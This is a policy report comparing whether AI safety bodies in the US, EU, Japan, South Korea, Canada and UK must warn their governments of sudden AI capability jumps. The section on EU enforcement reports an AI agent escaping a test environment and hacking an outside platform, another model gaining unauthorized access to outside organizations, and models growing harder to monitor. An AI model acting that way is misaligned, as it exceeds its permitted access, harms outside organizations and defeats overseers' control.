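The draft repeats the permission to write to the National Security Council and the yearly report on emerging capabilities, though the director would submit the report instead of the secretary. It adds a yearly report to Congress and the president on "critical safety incidents", with the first due by January 1, 2028. Such an incident is a failure of a model's safeguards, a loss of control over the model, or unauthorized access to its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). A capability jump wouldn't count as an incident, though it might cause one. The director would have to combine and anonymize the cases and leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, public safety or national security, so even the president's copy would lack many of the most important details.

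The fastest warning the draft requires would go to the center's director. Large developers would have to hire licensed outside auditors. If "emergent model capabilities" or other new information overturned an auditor's earlier finding that a company was keeping catastrophic risk acceptably low, the auditor would have seven days to report this to the director, including an assessment of whether a catastrophe was imminent. The developer would then have seven days to respond. This is a proper duty to warn, but the director would have no deadline for passing the warning on to the president or Congress.

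Both texts would also bar any government body from using information that a company had shared with the center to regulate that company's related activities, presumably to keep companies willing to share. A director could therefore warn the National Security Council about an alarming result from a voluntary test, but the government could not use that result as grounds for restricting the developer.

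H.R. 9363 would authorize $20 million a year for the center through fiscal year 2032, and its provisions on the center would expire five years after enactment. The Great American AI Act draft would authorize $100 million a year for three years, plus fees from auditors and large developers, and its section on the center would expire after three years. Congress gave the center up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*. That is about an eighth of the UK institute's budget.

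H.R. 9363 has made the clearer progress of the two texts, with unanimous approval from the House science committee. Roll Call reported that Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure. The bill still needed votes in the full House and the Senate, and any bill Congress hasn't passed when its session ends in early January 2027 will lapse. In November the center still had its $10 million, no permanent director, and a name that appears in neither text (ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026)), so neither seems to have become law.

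### The center's answers to the six questions

| Question | Memorandum of 2024 | Current task list | H.R. 9363 | Great American AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a trigger? | A yearly date, plus risks found in the first tests | No | A yearly date | Yearly dates |
| "Must" or "may"? | "Shall" | "Will" | "Shall" for the report to Congress, "may" for the White House | The same, plus a duty to advise the president |
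| Is there a named recipient? | The president and the national security adviser | No | Two committees of Congress | The same committees, and Congress and the president for incidents |
| Is there a deadline? | 270 days, then yearly | No | 90 days after the budget | 90 days after the budget, and January 1 for incidents |
| Must the recipient respond? | No | No | No | No |
| What is the legal footing? | A presidential memorandum of uncertain status | A department's statement and web page | A law, if passed, for five years | A law, if passed, for three years |

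The center's current task list includes no duty to warn. Its staff have recently begun reporting informally to a White House office, but they are not required to.

If Biden's memorandum is still in force, the center must send the president a report every year. It might also have to tell the national security adviser about risks it finds in testing, although Biden attached that requirement to the first round of tests and it arguably expired with them. Neither House text would restore that requirement. Both would replace a report to the president on test findings with a report to Congress on emerging capabilities, which is better for public accountability but probably slower.

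The American officials closest to having a duty to warn about AI may now work outside the center. On June 2, 2026, Trump ordered the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency to set up classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The Commerce Department has only a consulting role, through the director of NIST. The order doesn't mention the center, although Reuters reports that the center plays a part in the testing.

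The June order doesn't require anyone to alert the president. But the NSA belongs to the intelligence community, so the CRITIC directive would oblige its staff to send an alert if a test showed that an AI model posed a grave enough threat. The center's staff would have no such obligation, even if they got the same result from the same test.

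## The EU AI Office: powers to designate, monitor and investigate, and the expert alert

Unlike the UK institute and the US center, the EU AI Office regulates AI companies. It enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and include the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. The Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, so most of its powers legally belong to the Commission. The Act also provides for a panel of independent experts who can send the Office a formal notice of suspected risk, called a qualified alert.

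The Office therefore has a fair chance of hearing about a capability jump from companies or experts, but that does not establish whether it would then have to tell the EU's 27 national governments.

### What the founding decision asks for

The European Commission created the Office in January 2024, a few months before the AI Act became law. Its *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) gives the Office the task of "monitoring the emergence of unforeseen risks stemming from general-purpose AI models", partly by responding to the expert panel's alerts. The Office must also "monitor the evolution of AI markets and technologies".

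This is firmer than anything in the UK institute's founding paper, because the decision is a legal act and uses "shall". A sudden rise in capabilities could also easily create an unforeseen risk. But under the only passage about informing others, the Office is to help other Commission departments "raise awareness about emerging risks". The Office is also meant to cooperate with national authorities, but it has no instruction to alert them. The Commission can revise the decision without asking the European Parliament.

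### Which models count, and what companies must report

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, and Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the changes in the full text. The main changes are to parts of the Act not discussed in this section. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists later deadlines for high-risk AI systems, a ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, and less paperwork for smaller companies.

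The Act's strictest rules on general-purpose models apply to those "with systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model is in this category if it has "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has them if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single pieces of arithmetic, such as multiplying two decimal numbers) to train it. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each doing a thousand trillion of these operations a second, would pass the threshold in about 12 days.

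Article 52 requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will meet it. Notice can therefore come well before the model is finished, because companies plan their computing budgets before a long training run and may already know that they will cross the threshold. But the notice only has to show that the model qualifies. It doesn't have to describe what the model will be able to do, which the company may not know yet. The Commission learns that a large model is coming, but most large models are not capability jumps.

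A developer may argue in its notice that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, and the Commission may reject the argument. The Commission may also designate a model itself, on its own initiative or after a qualified alert. An annex to the Act lists the factors to consider, including the model's size, capability test results, autonomy and number of users. Designation is therefore how the Commission can catch a model that is more dangerous than its computing budget suggests. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date.

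Once a model is in the category, Article 55 requires its developer to test it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, and protect it against theft. The developer must also report serious incidents to the Office "without undue delay" and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, sets deadlines for first reports that range from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms.

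A serious incident under the Act involves actual harm, such as a death, serious damage to property or an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. If a company's staff discover in a simulation that their new model could shut down a power grid, the company has no serious incident to report, because no harm has occurred.

### What the Commission can do to a company

Under Article 91, the Commission may ask a developer for documents and information. The request must set a deadline, and a company that gives false or incomplete answers risks a fine. Article 92 allows the Office to evaluate a model if the developer's answers are insufficient, or to investigate the risks of a model in the top category. The Office must first consult the AI Board, a committee with one representative from each member state. It may then ask for access to the model through a programming interface or by other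 means, including the source code.

Article 93 also allows the Commission to ask a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A company that refuses faces a fine under Article 101 of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The system places firm obligations on companies but mostly gives the Commission powers it may choose not to use. The Commission could learn of an alarming model and lawfully decide to do nothing. A regulator needs some of that discretion because it can't investigate everything, but it means a government can't rely on the Commission to warn it.

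### How a qualified alert works

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out how the expert panel works. The panel may have up to 60 members, who serve two-year terms that the European Commission can renew. Members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. At least four-fifths must be nationals of the EU or of Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein, and no European country may have more than three.

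The European Commission announced its choice of 60 experts in June 2026 (*AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). They include Yoshua Bengio and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. Most members work in academia, according to the Commission, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Ireland chairs the panel. The regulation had already been in force for more than a year, but nobody could issue an alert until the panel had members. Claude Mythos Preview, which brought a leap in hacking ability, appeared that spring while the panel was still empty.

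Under Article 90 of the Act, the panel may issue a qualified alert if it has "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk category. Suspicion is a low bar, which helps when the evidence is new. But both grounds concern a particular model. If the panel concluded from a trend that AI systems in general would become far more dangerous within six months, it could say so in an ordinary opinion, but would struggle to fit that conclusion into a qualified alert.

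An alert must also name a contact at the company, describe the facts and give the panel's reasons. The panel may add anything else it considers relevant, including information its members gathered themselves.

Any member may start preparing an alert at any time. A simple majority of the panel must agree to issue it, which means 31 votes if all 60 seats are filled. The panel's voting rules must also provide for a "silence procedure", in which a proposal normally passes unless members object by a deadline. That might speed up the process, though the regulation leaves the details to the panel. The European Commission pays experts only for tasks that the Office has requested, so members who draft an alert on their own initiative are not paid for that work.

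Panel members may know less than their titles suggest, because they have no standing right to see a company's test results. An expert whom the Commission has appointed to lead a task can ask the Office to obtain documents from a company, but only with the support of a third of the panel, or 20 members. The Office then has two weeks to decide whether the request is necessary and proportionate. If it agrees and the Commission obtains the documents, only the lead expert and the contributors to that task may see them.

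The panel sends its alert through a secure channel, and the Office must process it within two weeks. The Office can request documents, evaluate the model, move toward restrictions or close the alert. The two weeks start only when the alert is complete, and the Office can ask for more information before it decides. A cautious official could therefore extend the deadline considerably.

The Office must give reasons when it refuses to obtain documents for the panel, but the regulation doesn't require it to give reasons when it closes an alert. This falls short of an "act or explain" rule because the Office must make a decision on the alert but doesn't have to justify it.

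### Whether the panel must warn

The alert is arguably a duty. Under Article 68, the panel "shall advise and support" the Office, including by alerting it to possible systemic risks. The European Commission's web page also lists these alerts among the panel's "core responsibilities".

But Article 68 refers to Article 90 for how alerts work, and under Article 90 the panel "may" provide one. The 2025 regulation uses the same verb for members preparing alerts. The Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) similarly describes the panel as "empowered" to alert the Office. The vote also suggests there is no duty, because it would be odd to let 60 people vote freely on an alert that the law required. The panel almost certainly has a power to warn but no duty to do so.

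The Office is the only named recipient of an alert. Experts may not reveal confidential information they learn through the panel, and the Commission can dismiss those who do. A member who learned from a company's documents that a jump in AI capabilities was coming could therefore urge colleagues to vote for an alert, but could not pass the documents to a minister in their home country.

### Whether the Office must tell governments

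The Act comes closest to a duty to warn governments in Article 90, which requires the Office to inform the AI Board of its measures under the enforcement articles. After a qualified alert, the Office must inform the Board before acting. It must also consult the Board before evaluating a model. National governments' representatives on the Board should therefore hear about a serious case before the Office starts testing the model.

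These rules apply only once the Office decides to act. If it closes an alert without acting, neither the Act nor the 2025 regulation clearly requires it to tell the Board about the alert. But the Office must report regularly to the Board on the panel's requests for company documents, including those it refuses. A government could therefore learn that the experts had been refused a document without being told that 31 of them had voted to issue an alert.

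Another gap arises when the Commission responds to an alert by moving a model into the systemic-risk category, because designation isn't one of the enforcement measures that the Office must announce to the Board first. Governments would eventually see the model's name on the published list, but they might not learn what had worried the experts.

The Office may choose to tell governments more than this, but no provision on general-purpose models obliges it to warn them that a capability jump is coming.

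### A dangerous model just below the threshold

Suppose a company sells a model in the EU that it trained with 9 × 10^24 operations, 10 percent below the threshold. On March 1, its staff discover that the model can take over a simulated hospital network without human help. Nobody expected this from a model of its size, and nobody has yet used it to attack a real hospital.

The company may not have to tell anyone. Because the model is below the threshold, the law doesn't presume that it has high-impact capabilities. If its abilities still match those of the most advanced models, the company must notify the Commission by March 15. Its lawyers could argue that one alarming skill does not put a model in that class, and they might be right. Article 55 doesn't require a report either, since it covers only models already in the systemic-risk category, and a simulated attack is not a serious incident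 anyway.

Now suppose an outside researcher finds the same ability and tells a panel member on March 10. The member has no obligation to act but drafts an alert, which a majority of the panel approves on March 24.

| Date | Who acts | What the rules require |
|---|---|---|
| March 1 | The company finds the ability | No immediate report |
| March 15 | The company | Must have notified the Commission if the model has high-impact capabilities |
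| March 10 to 24 | The expert panel | Nothing; it may issue an alert by majority vote |
| April 7 | The AI Office | Must have decided whether to act or close the alert, if the alert was complete |
| Before any enforcement measure | The AI Office | Must inform the AI Board |

On this fairly fast timetable, national governments might first hear of the ability on April 7, which is 37 days after the company found it. They could wait until late April or May if the Office asked for more evidence on April 6, and they might never hear of it if the Office closed the alert.

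The Commission would probably also want to designate the model as posing systemic risk before going much further, because the Office's power to investigate such risks by testing a model applies to models already in that category. After designation, the company would have to assess and reduce the risk and report any serious incidents. These duties would help protect against further unexpected dangers from the same model, but they would be a slow response to this one. A Commission official could phone all 27 health ministries on the first day, but no rule would require it.

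### How the Commission has used its powers since August 2026

On August 2, 2026, the Commission gained its powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). By October the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of its enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

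The Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. More than 30 companies received requests, some about safety and others about copyright, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026). The evaluation unit had roughly one person for each of these companies. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, writes that developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their duties under Article 55. The Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which could alert it to a jump that a company had kept quiet.

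The Office faced its first hard cases that summer, when an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. The Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, citing Euronews.

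The Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, whether they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). This matters especially for early warning, because an evaluator who can't follow how a model works may also miss what it can do.

On September 11, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). It does not appear to have done any of these yet. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cited a Bloomberg report that in early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in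 January. The Commission's spokesperson would say only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

The investigations may depend on an exemption for research. The AI Act generally doesn't apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during testing. Some lawyers therefore think the Act doesn't cover the incidents, while Stanciuc reports that they could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. A capability jump will normally show up first in a company's internal tests, so if the exemption is broad, the Office couldn't demand information when a warning would be most valuable. The notification rule is a good argument against reading the exemption that broadly, since a company may have to notify the Commission before it has finished training a model.

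There is no public sign that the Commission has designated a model against its developer's wishes or that the panel has issued a qualified alert. The panel could have issued an alert without the public knowing, because the 2025 regulation doesn't expressly require anyone to publish alerts. On October 9 the panel held a special meeting on loss of control, the difficulty of monitoring models, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that the panel then contributed questions to the requests sent to OpenAI and Anthropic. Experts who can shape an inquiry this way may see little need for a formal alert, but informal advice doesn't trigger the two-week deadline.

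Governments have had some briefings too. On November 18 the AI Board took stock of the latest AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research, according to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026). So national representatives heard about the developments most likely to produce a capability jump. The agenda also covered AI literacy and road tests for self-driving vehicles, and the Board didn't expect to meet again until early March. Such briefings are sensible, but if a jump happened in December, the Board would need a phone call or a special meeting to hear about it before March.

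The Office's information may also be unreliable. In an open letter described by Uuk, campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers pointed out that the Act's most demanding rules depend on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results. Without such checks, the Office could misinform governments even if it shared everything it knew.

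### The Office, the panel and the six questions

| Question | The Office to governments | The panel to the Office | Companies to the Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a trigger? | The Office's own decision to act or to evaluate a model | Suspicion of a concrete risk, or that a model belongs in the top category | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10^25 operations; separately, a serious incident |
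| "Must" or "may"? | "Must" for its measures; no rule for dangers | "May" | "Must" |
| Is there a named recipient? | The AI Board | The AI Office | The Commission, or the Office for incidents |
| Is there a deadline? | Before it acts on an alert | No | Two weeks; "without undue delay" for incidents |
| Must the recipient respond? | No | Yes, within two weeks, but without giving reasons | No |
| What is the legal footing? | An EU law and a Commission regulation | An EU law and a Commission regulation | An EU law |

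Of the three, only the companies have a true duty to warn, and it covers large models and actual harm better than unexpected abilities. The expert panel has a well-designed power to issue alerts, but no duty to do so. The Office must tell governments what it is about to do to a company, but it has no duty to warn them about a danger it doesn't act on.

The Commission could probably close part of this gap by itself, by amending its 2025 regulation to require the Office to pass every qualified alert to the AI Board within, say, 48 hours of receiving it. Changing the panel's "may" to "must" would be harder, because that word is in the Act, which only the European Parliament and the member states' governments can amend.

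## The Japanese, South Korean and Canadian institutes

The Japanese, South Korean and Canadian institutes have no duty to warn. Canada created its institute without a law, and Japan's 2025 AI law does not mention the Japanese institute. British ministers promised to put their institute into law but never did, so the British case can't show whether an Act would have created a duty to warn. South Korea is a better test because its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, has an article about the Korean institute, but the law makes surprisingly little difference.

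### Japan's institute and the agency that hosts it

Japan founded its institute on February 14, 2024, after Prime Minister Fumio Kishida asked for one the previous December. The founding document, an economy ministry press release titled *Launch of AI Safety Institute* (METI, 2024), lists three "provisional" responsibilities: studying criteria and standards for evaluating AI safety, examining evaluation methods, and working with institutes abroad. The institute's first job was therefore to work out how to test AI, rather than to test new models and report the results to a minister.

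Japan's institute is part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a public body overseen by the economy ministry and the Digital Agency. Its director, Akiko Murakami, is also the chief data officer of the insurance group SOMPO, according to AISI Japan's overview of its work, *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）について* (2026). Formally, bad news would probably have to pass through the IPA before it reached the ministry or the Digital Agency.

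The government did create a more direct route two weeks after the launch, when it set up an interministerial council to work out government policy on AI safety. Under its charter, *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート関係府省庁等連絡会議 設置要綱* (2024), from Japan's Cabinet Office, the council brings together Murakami, the heads of five research and technology bodies, and senior officials from across government, including the National Security Secretariat, the police and the defense ministry. These are the right people to warn, but the charter sets no meeting schedule and doesn't require the institute to tell them anything.

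No minister belongs to the council either. Sanae Takaichi, then the science minister, attended its 35-minute first meeting, according to the Cabinet Office's minutes, *議事要旨* (2024). She is now prime minister, so at least one person at the top of the Japanese government is familiar with the institute.

The institute reports to the ministries on its plans and results, and it publishes a yearly report on AI safety. Both are accounts of its own work, and neither has to cover what AI companies are about to do.

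### The AI Promotion Act and the prime minister's headquarters

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025, and it was fully in force by September 1. Its purpose, under Article 1 of *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律* (2025), is to improve people's lives and develop the economy by promoting AI research and use. The Act places no penalty-backed obligations on companies.

It also created an AI Strategy Headquarters, which the prime minister leads and the other cabinet ministers belong to. According to *JAI-Trust*, Murakami's (2026) presentation on the institute's work, the headquarters may ask other public bodies for the cooperation it needs. Prime Minister Takaichi could therefore ask the institute whether a jump in AI capabilities is close, and would presumably get an honest reply, but the institute has no obligation to raise the subject first.

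Article 16 of the Act comes closest to making someone responsible for watching for dangers. Under it, the state gathers information on trends in AI research and use, analyzes cases in which AI has harmed people's rights, and gives companies guidance. A conscientious official could use this task to look for a jump in AI capabilities. But the task belongs to the state as a whole, and the article doesn't name a minister who must receive the results.

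In September 2025 the headquarters added the AI Strategy Promotion Council to coordinate the ministries' work on AI. The AI minister chairs the council under the headquarters' founding decision, *人工知能戦略推進会議の開催について* (2025). Japan therefore has a council for the institute, a council under the AI minister and a headquarters under the prime minister. A warning could go to any of the three, which may be part of the problem, because each could reasonably assume that another had received it.

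### Growth in 2026

In April 2026, Japan's Cabinet Office described the institute's limits to officials in *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), a draft plan for strengthening it. The institute had 31 staff, some of whom also held other jobs, and a supplementary budget of ¥380 million for fiscal 2024. It could not build its own test tools or run its own evaluations, and it did not check models for backdoors or deliberate malfunctions. As a result, the Cabinet Office wrote, it had produced only guides for companies. The economy ministry had reached much the same view that January in *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (2026).

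An institute in that condition could hardly have warned anyone about a jump, whatever its legal duties. Prime Minister Takaichi had already told two ministers in December 2025 to aim for 200 staff, on a par with the UK institute. The supplementary budget for fiscal 2025 set aside ¥8.8 billion for the expansion, about 23 times the earlier sum. But the Cabinet Office plans slower growth, to 60 staff and then 100 by fiscal 2028, half of what Takaichi asked for.

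The plan also gave the institute a new three-part mission. Two parts concern spreading trustworthy AI products and making Japanese industry more competitive. The third is to help prevent threats to people's lives, property and national security by collecting, analyzing and sharing information and acting on it early. This is the closest thing to a request for warnings in any Japanese text. In May, Murakami presented the mission in more modest terms, under which the institute would "contribute from the technical side" to preventing such threats.

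Some of the planned work would help a great deal with warning. Staff would test whether new frontier models could be seriously misused. They would also collect reports of AI incidents and share them with the National Security Secretariat, the national cybersecurity office and the defense and economy ministries. The Cabinet Office specifically wanted incidents from abroad and information that isn't reported through existing channels. Early signs of a capability jump would generally fit that description.

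Still, in April the Cabinet Office proposed only to consider how such a system might work. Most of the sharing also concerned incidents, so it could miss abilities that nobody had yet misused, as the EU's incident reports could.

The same document compares other countries' institutes. The Cabinet Office summed up the British and American approach in English as "Measurement Science and avoiding surprise", and proposed that Japan borrow the best of that approach and two others. Its description of the Japanese model covers shared benchmarks, government testing and help with drafting rules, but does not mention avoiding surprise.

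### The bill that Japan is drafting

Japan may soon write its institute into law. Officials began reviewing the AI Promotion Act in October 2026, and on November 18 a Cabinet Office working group outlined five things an amended law should contain. Four of them concern companies, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案* (2026), a news report on the outline. Providers of highly capable AI would have to take safety measures and report serious harm, and the government could demand information and issue orders, with penalties for companies that refuse. The law would cover foreign companies if enough people in Japan used their services.

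The working group had good reason to want firmer powers. Some companies declined to cooperate with a government survey under Article 16, and the Act gave officials no power to compel them.

The fifth item is an expanded role for the institute, which the outline doesn't define, so a duty to warn could still be included. The working group's reasoning gives some support for one, since the group called it "indispensable" for the government to gather information quickly when serious harm has occurred or may occur. But the outline would give the government a right to question companies, which doesn't oblige the institute to report its own findings to a minister.

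Japan has also not settled what should trigger a company's report. Google asked the working group to limit reports to cases that had caused serious harm in Japan. Anthropic's Japanese arm went further, supporting legally required incident reports and a risk report every six months. If the Diet follows Google's advice, Japan's rule will have the same gap as the EU's.

Japan's government presented an outline of the bill on November 27 and wants to finish it early and send it to the Diet (Jiji Press, *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties*, 2026). The main concern is cyberattacks that exploit AI, which had already led the government to revise its national AI plan only six months after adopting it, with Claude Mythos in mind (Japan Herald, *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*).

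### South Korea's institute and its article in the AI Basic Act

South Korea's institute opened in November 2024 inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a large government-funded laboratory. It planned to employ about 30 people at first. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* points out that the institute is older than the law that supports it, the AI Basic Act, which the National Assembly passed in December 2024.

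Its legal basis is Article 12. In the English version of the Act from KLRI (2026), the Korea Legislation Research Institute, the article's heading is simply "AI Safety Institute". As passed in 2024, it allows the science minister to operate an institute that protects people's lives, health and property from AI risks. The institute's listed tasks are:

- defining and analyzing risks to AI safety
- research on AI safety policy
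- research on criteria and methods for evaluating safety
- research on safety technology and standards
- international cooperation
- helping companies meet the Act's safety requirements
- any other safety work that a presidential decree adds

Staff could interpret analyzing risks to include spotting a capability jump, but reporting risks isn't on the list. If a researcher defined a risk, analyzed it well and published the analysis in a journal, the institute would have done everything the Act requires. The last item is the most useful for anyone who wants a duty to warn, because the president could add a reporting task by decree without going back to the National Assembly.

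The Act also protects the institute less than it first appears to. Under it, the minister "may" operate an institute, so a future minister could arguably stop doing so without changing the law. This is much weaker than the permanence British ministers promised their own institute.

On the Korea AI Safety Institute's website, *AI Safety Policy* lists "national security risk response" and an "AI safety information system" among the institute's core responsibilities. Neither description sets a point at which someone must alert the minister, though both responsibilities sound like parts of a warning service.

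### Who hears from the Korean institute

The institute's findings would normally go through its host laboratory to the science ministry. The Presidential Council on National Artificial Intelligence Strategy is above the ministry, and Article 7 of the Act gives the council a legal basis. The president chairs the council, and most of its members come from the private sector, according to the law firm Shin & Kim. The institute has worked with the council's subcommittee on safety and trust, when the council had an earlier name.

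This gives the South Korean institute a possible route to the president that the Japanese and Canadian institutes may lack. But the route is better suited to policy advice than to urgent warnings. Officials would hesitate to discuss a dangerous and still secret ability of one company's model in front of a council with many members from business, some of whom may work for its competitors.

Safety isn't the council's main interest either. In February 2026 the council and the science ministry published their three-year plan, *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026). It aims to make South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers and covers 12 fields, from computing infrastructure and talent to culture and defense. None of the 12 has safety in its title, though some safety projects may come under the fields on regulation or international cooperation.

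Companies have firmer obligations than the institute does. Article 32 requires developers of the largest models to identify and reduce risks, monitor safety incidents, and send the science minister the results. A decree sets the main threshold at 10^26 training operations, ten times the EU's figure. The EU's safety duties had applied since August 2025, though Korean officials called Korea's a world first (Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*). A company's results could alert the minister to a jump in capabilities, but the Act only requires the company to report what it did about risks, not to forecast what its next model will be able to do.

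The Act requires companies to report on a specified subject to a named recipient, but it gives South Korea's institute a list of research topics rather than a duty to report.

### Canada's institute and its two research programs

Canada launched its institute on November 12, 2024, about two weeks before South Korea's opened. François-Philippe Champagne, then the industry minister, announced a budget of C$50 million over five years. That is C$10 million a year, less than the US center gets.

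The Canadian institute is part of Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, the federal industry department, but much of its research happens outside the department. CIFAR, a charity that funds university researchers, runs a program in which scientists largely choose their own questions. The National Research Council, the government's main research organization, runs projects on subjects the government chooses.

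The arrangement makes sense for a small institute in a country with unusually strong AI researchers. Japan's Cabinet Office grouped Canada with South Korea and Singapore as countries that rely on open-source tools and the research community. The arrangement is less suited to warning the government. A professor with a CIFAR grant who finds signs of a capability jump will probably write a paper about it, and ministers may learn of it only when the public does. The National Research Council's projects are more promising, because the government could ask for one on forecasting AI capabilities. Somebody would still have to decide that a forecast was alarming enough to take to a minister, and the institute's launch terms do not assign anyone that job.

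Canada once came fairly close to a duty to warn about AI, though it would have applied to companies. Its proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act would have required whoever was responsible for a high-impact AI system to notify a minister, as soon as feasible, if using the system caused or was likely to cause material harm, which would have included some harm that hadn't happened yet. The bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025, less than two months after the institute's launch.

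### What changed under Canada's AI minister

Prime Minister Mark Carney appointed Evan Solomon as Canada's first minister for AI in May 2025, which gave the institute an obvious person to warn. Before then, AI was one of many responsibilities of the industry minister, alongside areas such as car manufacturing and telecommunications.

In June 2025 Solomon said that Canada should put less emphasis on warnings and regulation and more on the economic benefits of AI. He was presumably talking about the public debate and not about confidential briefings, but the remark might have discouraged an official with an uncertain and unwelcome forecast.

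The institute continued as a research body. That July, it and the UK institute announced the Alignment Project, which funds research that could prove very valuable after a capability jump but doesn't pay anyone to watch for one. Solomon's appointment changed who would receive a warning from the institute, but not whether it had to give one.

### Six questions for three institutes

| Question | Japan | South Korea | Canada |
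|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a trigger? | No | No | No |
| "Must" or "may"? | Neither; the texts describe tasks | "May", for the minister's power to run an institute | Neither; the launch terms describe research |
| Is there a named recipient? | Not for warnings; plans and results go to the ministries | Not for warnings | No |
| Is there a deadline? | No | No | No |
| Must the recipient respond? | No | No | No |
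| What is the legal footing? | A press release and a council charter | Article 12 of the AI Basic Act | A government announcement and a budget |

South Korea does better than the others only on the last question. A law settles who runs an institute and what it works on, and it may make the institute harder to close. Legislators have to write a duty to warn into law, as Japan's did when they required the national weather agency to issue storm warnings.

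The Canadian institute has the weakest legal footing of the three, but it may ordinarily be the best placed to reach a minister. Its staff work in a government department that serves the AI minister, while staff at the Japanese and South Korean institutes work in research and technology bodies one step removed from government. A Canadian official who saw something alarming could ask for a meeting that afternoon. The official could also wait for better evidence without breaking any rule.

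## Who would receive a warning in London, Washington and Brussels

How fast a tester's warning reaches a head of government depends on who has to pass it on. In London and Washington, many of those people changed during 2026, and both governments moved their testers closer to the leader. Brussels has no single head of government, so a warning there has to reach the president of the Commission and then 27 national capitals.

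Suppose a tester finds that an unreleased model can do AI research better than the people who built it. The table shows the posts the finding would normally pass through.

| | London | Washington | Brussels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of the testing body | The UK institute's two directors | The US center's acting director, who also runs NIST | The director of the AI Office |
| Minister or equivalent | The AI minister | The commerce secretary | The technology commissioner, after the director-general for digital policy |
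| Ways round the minister | The AI Taskforce, the prime minister's AI adviser, GCHQ | Two White House offices, the intelligence director's task force | No formal one |
| At the top | The prime minister | The president | The Commission president and 27 national leaders |

### London after July 2026

Until July 2026, the UK institute belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and its findings went to a secretary of state in the Cabinet. Andy Burnham abolished that department soon after becoming prime minister. The institute moved to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the rest of government, according to *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), the fact sheet on the reorganization. At the end of November, the institute's website still described it as part of the abolished department.

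Burnham also created an Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which combines his Downing Street staff with the core of the Cabinet Office. It includes a new AI Taskforce, separate from the Frontier AI Taskforce that became the institute in 2023.

The Thursday finding would first go to the directors of the AI Security Institute, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell. They would probably cause the first delay, because a single surprising result is often a mistake in the test, and careful directors would want their staff to repeat the test before telling the prime minister. That could take several days.

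The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, comes next. The job was "a junior brief" until July, according to *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK’s first cabinet-level AI minister* (Stanciuc, 2026). Narayan attends Cabinet but is a minister of state, one rank below the secretaries of state who used to answer for the institute. The reorganization therefore moved the institute closer to the prime minister but gave it a less senior minister.

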